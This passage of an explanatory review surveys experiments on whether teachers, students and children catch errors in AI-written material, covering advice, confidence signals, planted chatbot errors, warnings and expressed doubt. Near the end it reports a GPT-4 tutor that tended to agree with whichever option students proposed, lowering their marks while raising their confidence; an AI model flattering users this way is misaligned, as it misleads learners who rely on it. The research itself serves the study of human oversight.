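| Verdict only | 70% / 74% | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Verdict and reason | 73% / 75% | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 71% / 76% | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Verdict, reason and highlighting | 73% / 77% | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

People judged the praise slightly more accurately with the AI's advice, but every combination of person and AI did worse than the AI alone. Accepting every AI verdict would have given a score of 80 per cent.

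The third column is the relevant one for oversight. Its top row gives tutors' errors on the cases GPT-4 got wrong when the tutors could not see its verdict, so it shows how hard those cases were. Tutors got 48 per cent of these cases right working alone, 34 per cent when they saw the verdict, and 25 per cent when they also saw a written reason. Total accuracy still rose, because GPT-4 was right four times as often as it was wrong and tutors also followed its good advice.

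Whether such advice helps therefore depends on how often it is wrong. For tutors who saw only a verdict, correct advice raised the chance of a correct judgement by about 4.5 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 14. If those effects stayed the same for a worse model, tutors would do better without the advice once more than about 24 per cent of it was wrong. For non-tutors, the limit would be about 29 per cent. A validator that is right 95 per cent of the time has an error rate far below both limits, but in the cases it gets wrong, its users may still make more mistakes than they would have made without it.

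Written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting had no clear effect on how often people followed the AI in either case. Neither had a clear effect on overall accuracy, and each added four to six seconds to judgements that had taken about six or seven seconds. In the traffic-light trial, however, reviewers worked faster with explanations. They were reading whole exam questions, so an explanation may have saved them some reading, whereas the praise in this experiment was often probably shorter than the reason given for the verdict.

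Two features of the design limit what the study can show about missed errors. In every set of 20, three of the AI's four mistakes were rejections of good praise and only one was an approval of bad praise, so most of the over-reliance that Chen and colleagues measured was people wrongly rejecting good praise. The highlights also marked words that met the standard for praise, whereas the interfaces in the previous section mark words that may be false.

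The researchers conclude that novices over-rely on AI and experts under-rely on it. The tutors overruled right advice more often, but they were no more accurate than the panel members when both worked alone, so they may not have been experts at this task. They were also much younger, averaging 22 years old against 39. In Greece, younger and more highly qualified teachers seemed to defer more. The two experiments don't support a simple rule about which staff make the best checkers.

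### Confident predictions and less effort

People may catch fewer errors when they have advice partly because they put less effort into checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured that effort directly. The participants were American adults from an online panel, not teachers, who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a link to a web search and, in most conditions, GPT-4o's calibrated estimate of the probability that it was true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

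In the first stage, 1,501 people checked 30 statements each. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave the statement a 50–50 chance of being true. This is sensible up to a point, since a calibrated AI is rarely wrong when it is certain. The reduced effort did only modest damage, which was most visible when the AI was confident that a statement was false. In those cases, the researchers estimated that people's own findings pointed to the right answer about 3 percentage points less often.

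A bigger problem was that people gave their own opinions too much weight. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29 per cent were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for making people trust the AI more. The same people checked less when the AI was confident and also followed it too little, so neither "automation bias" nor "distrust of AI" describes them well.

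Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and let *V*(*x*) be the share of correct answers that people give after seeing *x*. If the AI decides alone, it will choose the likelier answer and be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The decision should be automated when this probability is higher than *V*(*x*), and a person should decide when *V*(*x*) is higher.

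At an estimate of 57 per cent, people were right about 64 per cent of the time, which improved on the AI. They did slightly worse than the AI at an estimate of 81 per cent, when they were right about 79 per cent of the time. People and the AI were equally accurate at estimates of about 33 and 69 per cent. Human checking improves accuracy between those estimates, but outside that range it is better on average to accept the AI's answer without checking it. Agarwal and colleagues then tested five arrangements on new participants, who checked 40 statements each. The table also includes the AI working alone for comparison.

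| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, with no AI estimate | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, who see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people with no estimate for the statement | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

AI assistance is worthwhile when a person must make every decision, because it adds more than three points. But if the AI is allowed to decide the cases where its confidence is high, showing people its estimates on the remaining cases adds almost nothing, because low-confidence estimates contain little useful information.

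The signal in the third row, which the researchers call "Stoplight", is the closest in these experiments to a traffic light. It showed participants one of three probabilities (24, 57 or 81 per cent) instead of colours. The three levels worked as well as the exact figure, which suggests that designers can simplify a signal with little loss, provided that it measures correctness.

With a better model, the best division of labour leaves fewer statements for people to decide. The researchers predict that with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, people would decide 14 per cent of the statements, down from 45 per cent with GPT-4o. This division would be right 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 86.4 per cent for the AI alone and 83.0 per cent if people decided everything with the AI's estimates in view. They assume that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024.

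This reasoning supports the basic idea of letting green items through and sending amber ones to a person. But it depends on a calibrated probability of being correct, which the researchers obtained by comparing the AI's scores with known answers for about 42,000 statements. Few schools have comparable data for their own questions. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious and requires a true-or-false decision on every statement. A department choosing quiz questions can instead discard a question and generate another. If a validator gives a key a 70 per cent chance of being right, the department has no reason to accept a 30 per cent risk of error merely because a tired reader would do no better.

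### Why people miss rare errors

Errors were common in most of these experiments. The advice in Chen and colleagues' experiment was wrong one time in five, and every grade in the Greek experiment was wrong. But most audits of newer AI-written material find errors in a few per cent of it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial described in a later section, tutors flagged factual errors in only five of 3,617 drafted messages.

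Psychologists have studied how the rarity of targets affects visual search since Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published "Rare items often missed in visual searches" in 2005. In the usual experiment, a participant looks at a series of displays and reports whether each contains a target, such as a letter T among many Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. The displays are equally difficult, and the researcher changes only how many of them contain a target. People typically miss about 10 per cent of the targets when half the displays contain one, and 30 to 40 per cent when few do.

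Many laboratories have repeated the result. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate two possible causes. When targets are rare, people might become worse at telling them from other objects, or they might want more evidence before they answer "present". Their ability hardly changed, but the evidence they wanted rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift. The researchers found no sign that professional searchers such as radiologists were immune. The true average shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

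Extremely rare items can be even harder to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Five errors in 3,617 messages is a rate of 0.14 per cent, counting only the errors that tutors noticed.

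Checking a worksheet differs from scanning an X-ray, and feedback may explain part of the difference. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each display whether they had been right. In some tasks where people judge one thing at a time, such as whether two photographs show the same face, the effect appeared only with such feedback. A teacher who approves a question usually hears nothing more about it, which may protect her from this effect. Flags could undo this protection, because a teacher who inspects 13 flagged items for each real error, as in the earlier example with a 1 per cent error rate, learns that the other 12 had no error.

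Better models could still leave pupils with fewer errors, even if they made teachers' checking much less effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better model reduces the errors in a batch of 200 items from 20 to 4, while the teacher's miss rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. Her pupils would then see 1.6 errors on average instead of 4.

Researchers disagree about what causes the misses, and the remedy depends on the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, easily reduced misses by letting people correct a response, which suggests that many were hasty answers. A review tool could do the same with a button that withdraws the last approval. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to drifting attention, and an undo button won't help someone who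 never noticed the error.

Other remedies have a mixed record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier attempts, which included slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by scattering known targets through the search and telling people afterwards whether they had found them. The benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind had appeared among the known ones. A department that planted wrong keys in a batch to keep reviewers alert might therefore do little to help them find a second correct answer.

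### What people infer from a missing flag

Flags also affect how people judge items without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who saw no notices gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. People who saw notices gave an average of 0.187 to false headlines with a notice and 0.229 to those without one. They also rated true headlines higher, by a similar amount. These differences are tiny, although the study pooled five sessions with the same design. The rise for false headlines without a notice was about a third as large as the fall for those with one.

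The second, larger study, of 1,568 people who sometimes shared political news, found the same pattern. One group saw "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. They would consider sharing 16 per cent of the stamped headlines and 36 per cent of the unstamped false ones. A group that saw no stamps would consider sharing 30 per cent of the false headlines.

The researchers use a model of rational belief to show that trusting unflagged material more is reasonable up to a point. In the earlier invented batch of 200 items, 5 per cent of all items were wrong but only 1.2 per cent of the unflagged ones, so a teacher is right to trust the unflagged items more. If the signal instead flags only 2 of the 10 errors, along with the same 19 sound items, 8 of the 179 unflagged items (4.5 per cent) are wrong, and she has almost no reason to trust them more than the batch as a whole.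 The two batches look much alike on the screen, with 27 flags in the first and 21 in the second.

Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. When they stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines as well, the extra trust in unstamped headlines disappeared and slightly reversed, presumably because people could now tell that nobody had checked those headlines. An interface that highlights doubtful passages could likewise mark which sentences a program has compared with a source and which it has not examined.

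Traffic-light sorting already gives every item a colour, so green acts like the "TRUE" stamp. That stamp raised people's willingness to share true headlines from 41 to 46 per cent, which did no harm because the headlines were true. But a green light that certifies only a question's cognitive level could similarly increase trust in a wrong answer key.

### Planted errors in AI-written material

A direct test would give teachers a batch of AI-written questions or lessons containing known errors and show the lights to a random half of the teachers. It would then count the errors each group let through, counting those in green items separately. None of the experiments described here does this with teachers, and such studies seem to be rare, if any exist.

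Cost may be part of the reason. Suppose teachers without lights catch 60 per cent of errors, and a researcher wants to detect a fall to 45 per cent among items marked green. Each group must then see about 170 errors by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect). If one green item in 20 is wrong, 34 teachers per group would be enough, each reading 100 green items in a little over an hour. If one in 100 is wrong, the study needs 170 teachers per group. Both numbers are minimums, because errors that the same teacher reads are not independent tests. Planting more errors would save money, but the work on rare targets suggests that teachers would then catch a larger share than they do in ordinary use.

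## Experiments on whether learners notice errors

Researchers have put known errors in AI output and recorded which learners caught them. Tests of this kind seem to be missing for teachers. In one experiment learners reported about 15 per cent of the errors, and in another they rejected about 92 per cent. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what the researchers asked learners to do.

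### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied 177 college students and adult learners as they learned introductory statistics in an online environment similar to a Coursera course. They worked through practice problems and could ask a chatbot for help at any time. For some participants, the researchers programmed the chatbot to make a specific factual error about the topic they were learning.

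Participants could use an online textbook and search engines throughout, every chatbot reply had a report button, and the researchers offered a small payment for reporting problems. Even so, learners had only about a 15 per cent chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university. Learners who encountered errors averaged 25 to 30 per cent on the practice problems, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for those who encountered none.

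Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the scores suggest that most did not notice. If everyone who noticed did as well as the error-free group, and everyone who missed the error got the problem wrong, then about 44 per cent of learners noticed (27.5 divided by 63, using the middle of each range). The share would be lower if some learners who missed the error still got the problem right. It could be higher if some realised the chatbot was wrong but couldn't work out the right answer.

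The study was quasi-experimental, so random assignment did not fully determine who met errors. Li and colleagues estimated the errors' effect with a statistical model, but other differences between the groups could account for part of the gap, though probably not for 30 points or more. They also found that undetected errors lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed at the subject. This makes sense if learners blame themselves when their answers are wrong, like the pupil who picks 31 in the prime-number quiz and loses the mark.

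People with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, while women and people who knew less statistics lost more accuracy on the practice problems. If reporting were a good measure of who was misled, the same groups should have done worse on both. Either reporting is an imperfect measure or, with only 177 participants, the differences between groups are too uncertain to interpret closely.

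### Why learners did not check

Many learners checked a reply only when it conflicted with something they already believed. This saves effort for people who know the subject but fails for beginners. A pupil who has no idea whether 31 is prime has no reason to check the textbook when the chatbot says it isn't. Other participants assumed the chatbot knew better than them, especially when the topic was new to them. Its fluent, confident wording encouraged this assumption, and people who trusted it less reported more of its errors.

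In a later paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, the same team (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds mental overload and a preference for short-term gains to the list of causes. The next section describes the paper's test of a chatbot that expresses doubt.

Stevens News reports that Li advises waiting to introduce chatbots until after students have first learned a concept, for instance when they are revising for a test. Students using the chatbot would then be better able to catch its errors, but beginners would not get its help when they may need it most.

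### Physics solutions that students were asked to judge

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) used real errors made by a model. To find these errors, they sent screenshots of multiple-choice questions from two standard physics tests to GPT-5.1 and asked it to reply with a single letter. They asked each question 100 times, and the model had no memory of earlier attempts.

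| | Mechanics | Electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 26 |
| Share of all answers that were right | 76.25% | 57.12% |
| Questions right in all 100 trials | 11 | 11 |
| Questions never right | 3 | 2 |

On two of the mechanics questions, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in all 100 trials. On one question about electricity and magnetism, it never chose the right option and chose the same wrong one 87 times. Repeated sampling would rate these answers as highly consistent, as the section on automatic signals explained. Newer models would probably score better on both tests.

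Deutsch and Oca then surveyed 38 engineering students at one university, all of whom had taken or were taking a course in at least one of the two subjects. Each student saw four questions with GPT-5.1's chosen answers and brief rationales, and judged whether each solution was correct. They were told not to use AI.

| Solution shown | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
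| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

Students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9 per cent) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1 per cent). This finding is reversed in one sentence of the paper's results section, where students are described as less accurate at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but it is correct in the discussion section.

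About nine in ten students caught the errors in the two wrong solutions. Repeated sampling would tend to miss these errors, because GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer to those questions in most trials.

The students' apparent scepticism of AI comes largely from one question. Twelve of the 16 false alarms were about the same correct solution, on electricity and magnetism. On the other correct solution, the false-alarm rate was 10.5 per cent, close to the miss rate. If the overall rates held elsewhere, students' rejections, like automatic flags, would become less reliable as errors became rarer. With 5 wrong solutions in every 100, roughly four in five rejections would be mistaken.

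Students were mostly very confident whether or not they were right, including in several of the six wrong acceptances. Those who used AI more often tended to get fewer of the four judgements right (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). Those who rated themselves better at detecting hallucinations also tended to score lower, but that correlation (−0.30) could more easily be due to chance.

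The score behind the first result counts all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent AI users may therefore have been no more likely than others to accept a wrong solution, although Deutsch and Oca describe the result as a link between frequent AI use and poorer detection of hallucinations. The correlation also can't show that using AI weakens judgement, since students who find physics hard may use AI more. The relation seemed to run the other way in the statistics experiment, where people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. Neither result is strong enough to show whether a school's heaviest AI users need the most help.

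### Noticing an error and judging a solution

For an error to count as caught in the statistics experiment, a learner had to suspect a reply while concentrating on a practice problem, then stop work to check it. She had to find the relevant part of the textbook and understand it, though she was still learning the material. If the book and the chatbot disagreed, she had to conclude that the chatbot was wrong and that she had not misread either of them, and then press the button.

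The physics survey removed most of these steps. The question "is this solution correct?" prompted students to suspect an error, and checking did not interrupt anything because judging the solution was the whole task. A student could solve the problem, compare her answer with GPT-5.1's and reject the solution if the answers differed, without having to find the faulty step or supply a correction.

General suspicion explains little of the students' success at catching errors. They rejected 21 per cent of the correct solutions. Even if suspicion alone led them to reject the same share of wrong ones, they would still have had to recognise about 90 per cent of the errors to reach the observed rate.

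The studies also differ in other ways that could account for much of the gap:

- **Prior knowledge.** The engineering students had studied physics at university, while the statistics learners were beginners.
- **The errors.** Deutsch and Oca chose two wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on basic concepts. Another pair might have been much harder to spot.
- **How common errors were.** Half of the solutions in the survey were wrong, which suits a suspicious reader.
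- **The sample.** The 38 students volunteered in response to flyers and emails and finished a survey about AI errors, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

People can miss errors even when they are asked to judge an answer. Deutsch and Oca cite a study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in which participants failed to detect errors in nearly 40 per cent of cases. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites another in which medical trainees detected hallucinations with 55 per cent accuracy, falling to 44.2 per cent in complex clinical cases. Subject knowledge and the difficulty of the case seem to matter at least as much as being asked to judge.

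AI help can also narrow what people look for, even when their task is to find errors. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints about an incorrect solution with help from a GPT model's hints. They tended to overlook errors that the model's hints had missed. Delaying the model's hint did not obviously protect them. About 39 per cent of students who got the delayed hint wrote hints that showed signs of being made worse by the AI's, such as redundant information, compared with 17 per cent of those who got ordinary AI assistance.

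To isolate the effect of asking learners to judge replies, researchers could show the same errors to similar learners, ask a random half to judge each reply, and let the others study with a report button. If each learner saw one error, about 120 learners per group would be enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 15 to 30 per cent. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison.

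The statistics experiment better reflects what happens when pupils study alone with a chatbot. The physics survey is closer to a classroom exercise in which a teacher hands out AI-written solutions and tells students that some are wrong.

### When wrong feedback still helped

A missed error does not always prevent learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four versions of an online mathematics tutor. Each learner worked on twelve problems covering three learning objectives. One group got accurate feedback written by a language model, a second got feedback with errors in half of the messages, a third got feedback with errors in every message, and a fourth got no feedback. The researchers measured how much learners improved on the same test questions from before to after each lesson.

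Learners whose feedback was always accurate and learners whose feedback always contained errors both gained significantly more than the group with no feedback. All four groups saw the test questions twice, so familiarity with the questions cannot explain the difference. The group with errors in half its feedback messages did not show a significant gain.

The learners whose feedback was always wrong also spent more time on the problems and felt more confused than those with no feedback. Across the groups, learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those who knew more mathematics at the start were better at recognising faulty feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the learners whose feedback was always wrong noticed a problem and thought harder about the feedback. Their summary is inconsistent about whether this group found the feedback more or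 less useful, so that result is best left aside.

This explanation fits earlier work on faulty examples. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites studies in which students who corrected wrong solutions understood the ideas better than students who saw only right ones. Teachers who use such exercises normally tell students that the solution is wrong, but a chatbot does not. Herklotz and colleagues also thought that noticing errors in exam feedback might strengthen learning, as long as students were confident about what they had noticed.

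A simpler possible explanation is that students may learn from the correct parts of a faulty feedback message. If a worked solution sets up an equation correctly but contains an arithmetic error, the student can still learn the method. To separate this effect from that of harder thinking, researchers would have to vary the kind of error as well as the number of faulty messages.

The result for the half-wrong group is harder to interpret. Perhaps learners who get only wrong feedback soon stop relying on it, while those who get a mixture can't tell which messages to doubt. But with only about 63 people in each group, the half-wrong group may have differed from the others only by chance.

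The results of the trial and the statistics experiment seem to conflict on how much harm errors do, but the two studies used different comparisons. Steinbach and colleagues found that faulty feedback was better than none, whereas Li and colleagues found that a faulty chatbot was much worse than an accurate one. Both findings could be true of the same product. The studies also measured different outcomes. Scores on practice problems show the immediate effect of a misleading reply, and a later test shows how much of that effect remains.

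The results conflict more directly on prior knowledge. In the statistics experiment, errors harmed beginners' learning more, but in the mathematics trial, prior knowledge affected only how accurate people thought the feedback was. With groups of 63, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference in learning.

In the mathematics trial, Steinbach and colleagues tested error rates of 50 and 100 per cent, far above those in recent audits, so the trial does not show that errors in an ordinary product are harmless. The researchers think learners made the extra effort because they became suspicious, and a learner who sees one wrong message after thirty good ones has little reason to become suspicious.

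### Children and chatbots they had designed

Children might look more critically at a chatbot they have built themselves. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes work with 115 learners aged about 8 to 18 in three workshop programmes in the United States. The learners gave a chatbot a purpose, a personality and rules, and set sliders for qualities such as how confident it should sound. They then tested the chatbot and revised its design.

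The system planted errors in the chatbot's replies without telling the children. For each message, a separate model graded the child's saved design for clarity, specific rules and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be wrong but still fluent. The errors stopped once no grade was low.

The 39 older participants, aged 10 to 18, rated their own awareness of hallucinations before and after the workshop. The average rose from 0.81 to 1.35 in the middle-school group and from 1.04 to 1.65 in the high-school group, on a five-point scale that apparently runs from −2 to 2. The workshops also taught participants about hallucinations directly and had no comparison group, so the rise can't be attributed to the planted errors alone. The ratings reflect participants' beliefs about their own skill, and in the physics survey, students who rated themselves highly did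 no better. Ozturk and colleagues do not report what share of the planted errors participants caught.

The system may also have misled students about how well clearer instructions prevent errors. One middle-school student saw many errors, added a rule telling the chatbot always to double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot". The rule may have helped because it was more specific, which improved the chatbot design's grade and switched off the planted errors. With an ordinary chatbot, a clearer instruction does not guarantee true answers.

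Some participants did not equate trustworthiness with being right. Of 34 hobby chatbots built by middle-school students, five were meant to give wrong answers and five to give nonsense or go off topic. One student called both of their chatbots, one of them deliberately wrong, "pretty trustworthy" because each did what it was meant to do. If a pupil says that she trusts a chatbot, a teacher may therefore need to ask what she trusts it to do. Elementary and middle-school students also set their chatbots to sound more confident than high-school students did, but age may not be the reason, because the three programmes differed in format and content.

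*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha et al., 2026) describes the youngest group, apparently the same 76 children, in more detail. The children were 7 to 9 years old, and each designed a talking version of a favourite toy. During the second week the class read *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, and teachers switched on the planted errors just before a lesson on AI mistakes. The system might, for example, change three apples to five. In the lesson, children were asked to check the toy's answers against the book.

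The researchers found 58 episodes in the conversation logs in which a toy's behaviour clearly departed from what a child expected. Only 7 concerned facts. In 36, the toy forgot or contradicted something already established, such as its name. The child corrected or reminded it in nearly all of these 36 episodes ("Your name is Will"). Children can recognise a wrong name without looking anything up when they chose the name themselves.

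Children usually persisted when they disputed a fact. All seven disputes involved a correction, and in six the child pressed the point and then tested the toy again. One child, told that the caterpillar had not eaten on Thursday, accused the toy of lying and then asked about other days. Nineteen of the 68 children with usable conversations also tested their toys with a false statement, such as saying that the caterpillar ate two pears on Wednesday, to see whether the toy would correct it.

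The seven episodes don't give a detection rate. The researchers could include a mismatch only when there was evidence of what the child expected, so they would usually have missed a wrong answer that the child believed. The toys probably gave many more than seven wrong answers, since children sent 496 messages testing the toys' knowledge or accuracy, and the toys ran on a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, in a system that added errors of its own. Children seem not to have challenged most of these wrong answers.

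## Experiments with warnings, expressed doubt and shorter answers

The children who designed talking toys often corrected them about names but seldom about facts. Designers of learning software can't give pupils the knowledge they lack in advance, but they can add a warning, have a chatbot express doubt, or shorten its replies. Experiments on these changes measure three outcomes. Suppose a chatbot tells a pupil that 31 is not prime. She detects the error if she realises that the statement is false. She avoids the wrong answer if she doesn't use it, even if only because she ignored the chatbot. She learns if she can later recognise primes without help. A change that improves one outcome may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

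### Shorter replies and constant doubt

In their 2026 follow-up on imperfect chatbots, Li and colleagues tested two changes with learners of a science or mathematics subject. One made the chatbot's replies shorter, and the other made it express uncertainty in every reply. In the team's earlier experiment, the chatbot always sounded confident, and learners had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error. The new study was again quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups of learners may explain part of the results.

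Shorter replies improved detection of errors that involved a logical fallacy. An invented example is "All primes above 2 are odd. 27 is odd. So 27 is prime." A pupil can spot the faulty reasoning without looking anything up, and is more likely to do so when the reply is short. Close reading helps less with a false definition, such as "the median is the most common value", which a beginner has to look up. Learners who got shorter replies did not consult other resources more often, so shortening replies probably does little to help them catch false definitions.

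When the chatbot constantly expressed doubt, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. One plausible reason is that learners also disregarded correct help. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make expressions of doubt more credible and keep learners engaged with the subject even when they stop using the chatbot.

### Why constant doubt cannot locate an error

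Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a pupil 100 replies, 5 of them wrong, and she has time to check 20. If every reply expresses doubt, she has no reason to check one before another, and 20 chosen at random will contain one error on average. If only 20 replies express doubt, and 4 of the 5 wrong ones are among them, she can find four errors by checking those 20.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the general reason. The odds that a reply is wrong, once the pupil has seen the doubt, are

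odds before × (share of wrong replies with doubt ÷ share of right replies with doubt).

Suppose 5 of an AI's 100 replies are wrong. If it expresses doubt in every reply, the odds that a doubtful reply is wrong stay at 5 to 95. If it expresses doubt in 4 of the 5 wrong replies and 16 of the 95 correct ones, doubt is 4.75 times as common among wrong replies as among correct ones, and the odds rise to 4 to 16. A doubtful reply is then wrong 20 per cent of the time, and a reply without doubt is wrong about 1 per cent of the time.

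Constant doubt can still tell a new user that the system makes mistakes, and it may make her more cautious about every reply. That caution would reduce the adoption of wrong answers, as Li and colleagues found, but she would also reject correct ones. If five of 100 replies are wrong and she rejects 20 of the 100 regardless of content, she avoids one wrong reply on average and loses 19 right ones.

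### Doubt that follows the errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how much it matters where an AI system expresses doubt. Participants collaborated with the system rather than studying a subject, and the researchers recorded how often they accepted its output at each turn. In one condition, the researchers placed doubt on exactly the turns that were wrong, which a real product could not do. In another, the system expressed doubt based on an entropy measure of its own uncertainty, and 69 per cent of the turns it marked were wrong. The table compares how often participants accepted the same kinds of turn with and without each design.

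| | Accepted in the comparison condition | Accepted with this design |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubt on exactly the wrong turns** | | |
| Wrong turns, all with doubt | 59% | 34% |
| Right turns, none with doubt | 79% | 74% |
| **Doubt from the system's own measure** | | |
| Wrong turns with doubt | 57% | 41% |
| Right turns with doubt | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong turns without doubt | 56% | 62% |

Expressing doubt on every wrong turn and no right ones reduced acceptance of wrong turns by about 25 percentage points and had no clear effect on acceptance of right ones. The doubt that the system itself expressed was much less useful. Acceptance of wrong turns fell by 16 points, which could be due to chance, and acceptance of right turns that it wrongly marked fell by about 37 points. Out of 100 marked turns, 69 would be wrong and 31 right, so people would accept about 11 fewer of each.

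A warning signal would usually do worse on teaching material, because errors there are rarer. In the earlier invented batch of 200 items with 5 per cent errors, the signal flagged 8 wrong items and 19 right ones. If learners reacted to those flags as these participants did, they would reject about one more wrong item and seven more right ones. A learner who rejects a right answer may lose only the time it takes to look it up, but a beginner who cannot find or follow the textbook passage may be left without an answer.

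In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues recorded how high-school students used a chatbot to answer questions about current events. Students checked the chatbot's answer against another source in 3 of 16 cases when it came without a caveat, and in 6 of 10 when the chatbot mentioned the limits of its knowledge or advised checking. One student accepted a confident wrong answer, then checked a later one that came with a caveat. The counts are small and some come from the same students, but they suggest that learners notice doubt when only some replies express it.

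The absence of a caveat was poor evidence that an answer was accurate. When the chatbot gave an answer, it was wrong 71 per cent of the time, since many of the events had happened after its training data ended. When a system expresses doubt about only some of its answers, learners who sensibly trust the others more are therefore exposed to any error it states with confidence. This may explain the rise from 56 to 62 per cent in the table for turns where the chatbot was wrong but expressed no doubt, though a six-point change is weak evidence.

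### A warning attached to correct hints

Most products use a fixed warning, which expresses the same doubt about every answer. In autumn 2025, Nagashima and colleagues tested one with seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, at a secondary school in Tokyo. The students practised solving pairs of linear equations with a tutoring program where a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. The researchers wrote fixed rules for all the fox's messages, so none came from a language model or contained an error.

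The researchers randomly chose twelve students in each of seven classes to see a pop-up message. It began "Maddox can make mistakes" and told them to read his messages carefully and "think critically" about his guidance. The other students saw "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" Each message appeared three times, once before each new method of solving the equations. The analysis included 252 students after absences.

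| Average per problem-solving step | Warned of mistakes | Told to read carefully | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint requests | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Error rate | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Time spent | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.39 |

The *p* value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the message had no effect. Warned students asked for about 45 per cent more hints, and the groups did not differ clearly in errors or time. Over 20 steps, the warning would lead to about seven extra hint requests. Because there were no mistakes in the material to catch, the experiment isolates the side effects of a warning. Whether the extra requests are a drawback depends on how students used the hints, because a hint can clarify a step or let a student avoid thinking about it.

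Nagashima and colleagues suggest that warned students may have asked for another hint to clarify one they doubted, or become more aware of their own uncertainty. The warning mentioned mistakes but also told students to "think critically" about the guidance, so a simpler possibility is that some requested more guidance in order to do that. The students did not stop using the fox, as they might have if the warning had destroyed their trust. Hint requests varied widely within both groups, so a few students who asked for very many hints could account for much of the difference.

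The experiment could not measure whether students detected or avoided wrong answers. The researchers had planned to measure learning with tests before and after the practice, but class cancellations kept many students from taking the second test, so the researchers did not report the scores.

### Disclaimers when the advice was bad

An earlier classroom experiment happened to test a warning on a tutor that gave bad advice. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues studied 199 students in an upper-year database course at a Canadian university in March and April 2024. Each student answered a difficult question alone, then could revise the answer after talking to a tutor built on GPT-4. Any number of the question's five options could be right.

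The tutor ended its replies with a disclaimer for about half of the students, chosen at random. The other students saw none. The model wrote each disclaimer itself, so the wording varied. One version was "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

On this question, students tended to ask the tutor whether a particular option was correct, and it tended to agree, which was especially unhelpful because one option was "None of these". On average, students' marks fell by 0.10 out of 1 when they revised their answers, but their confidence in those answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale.

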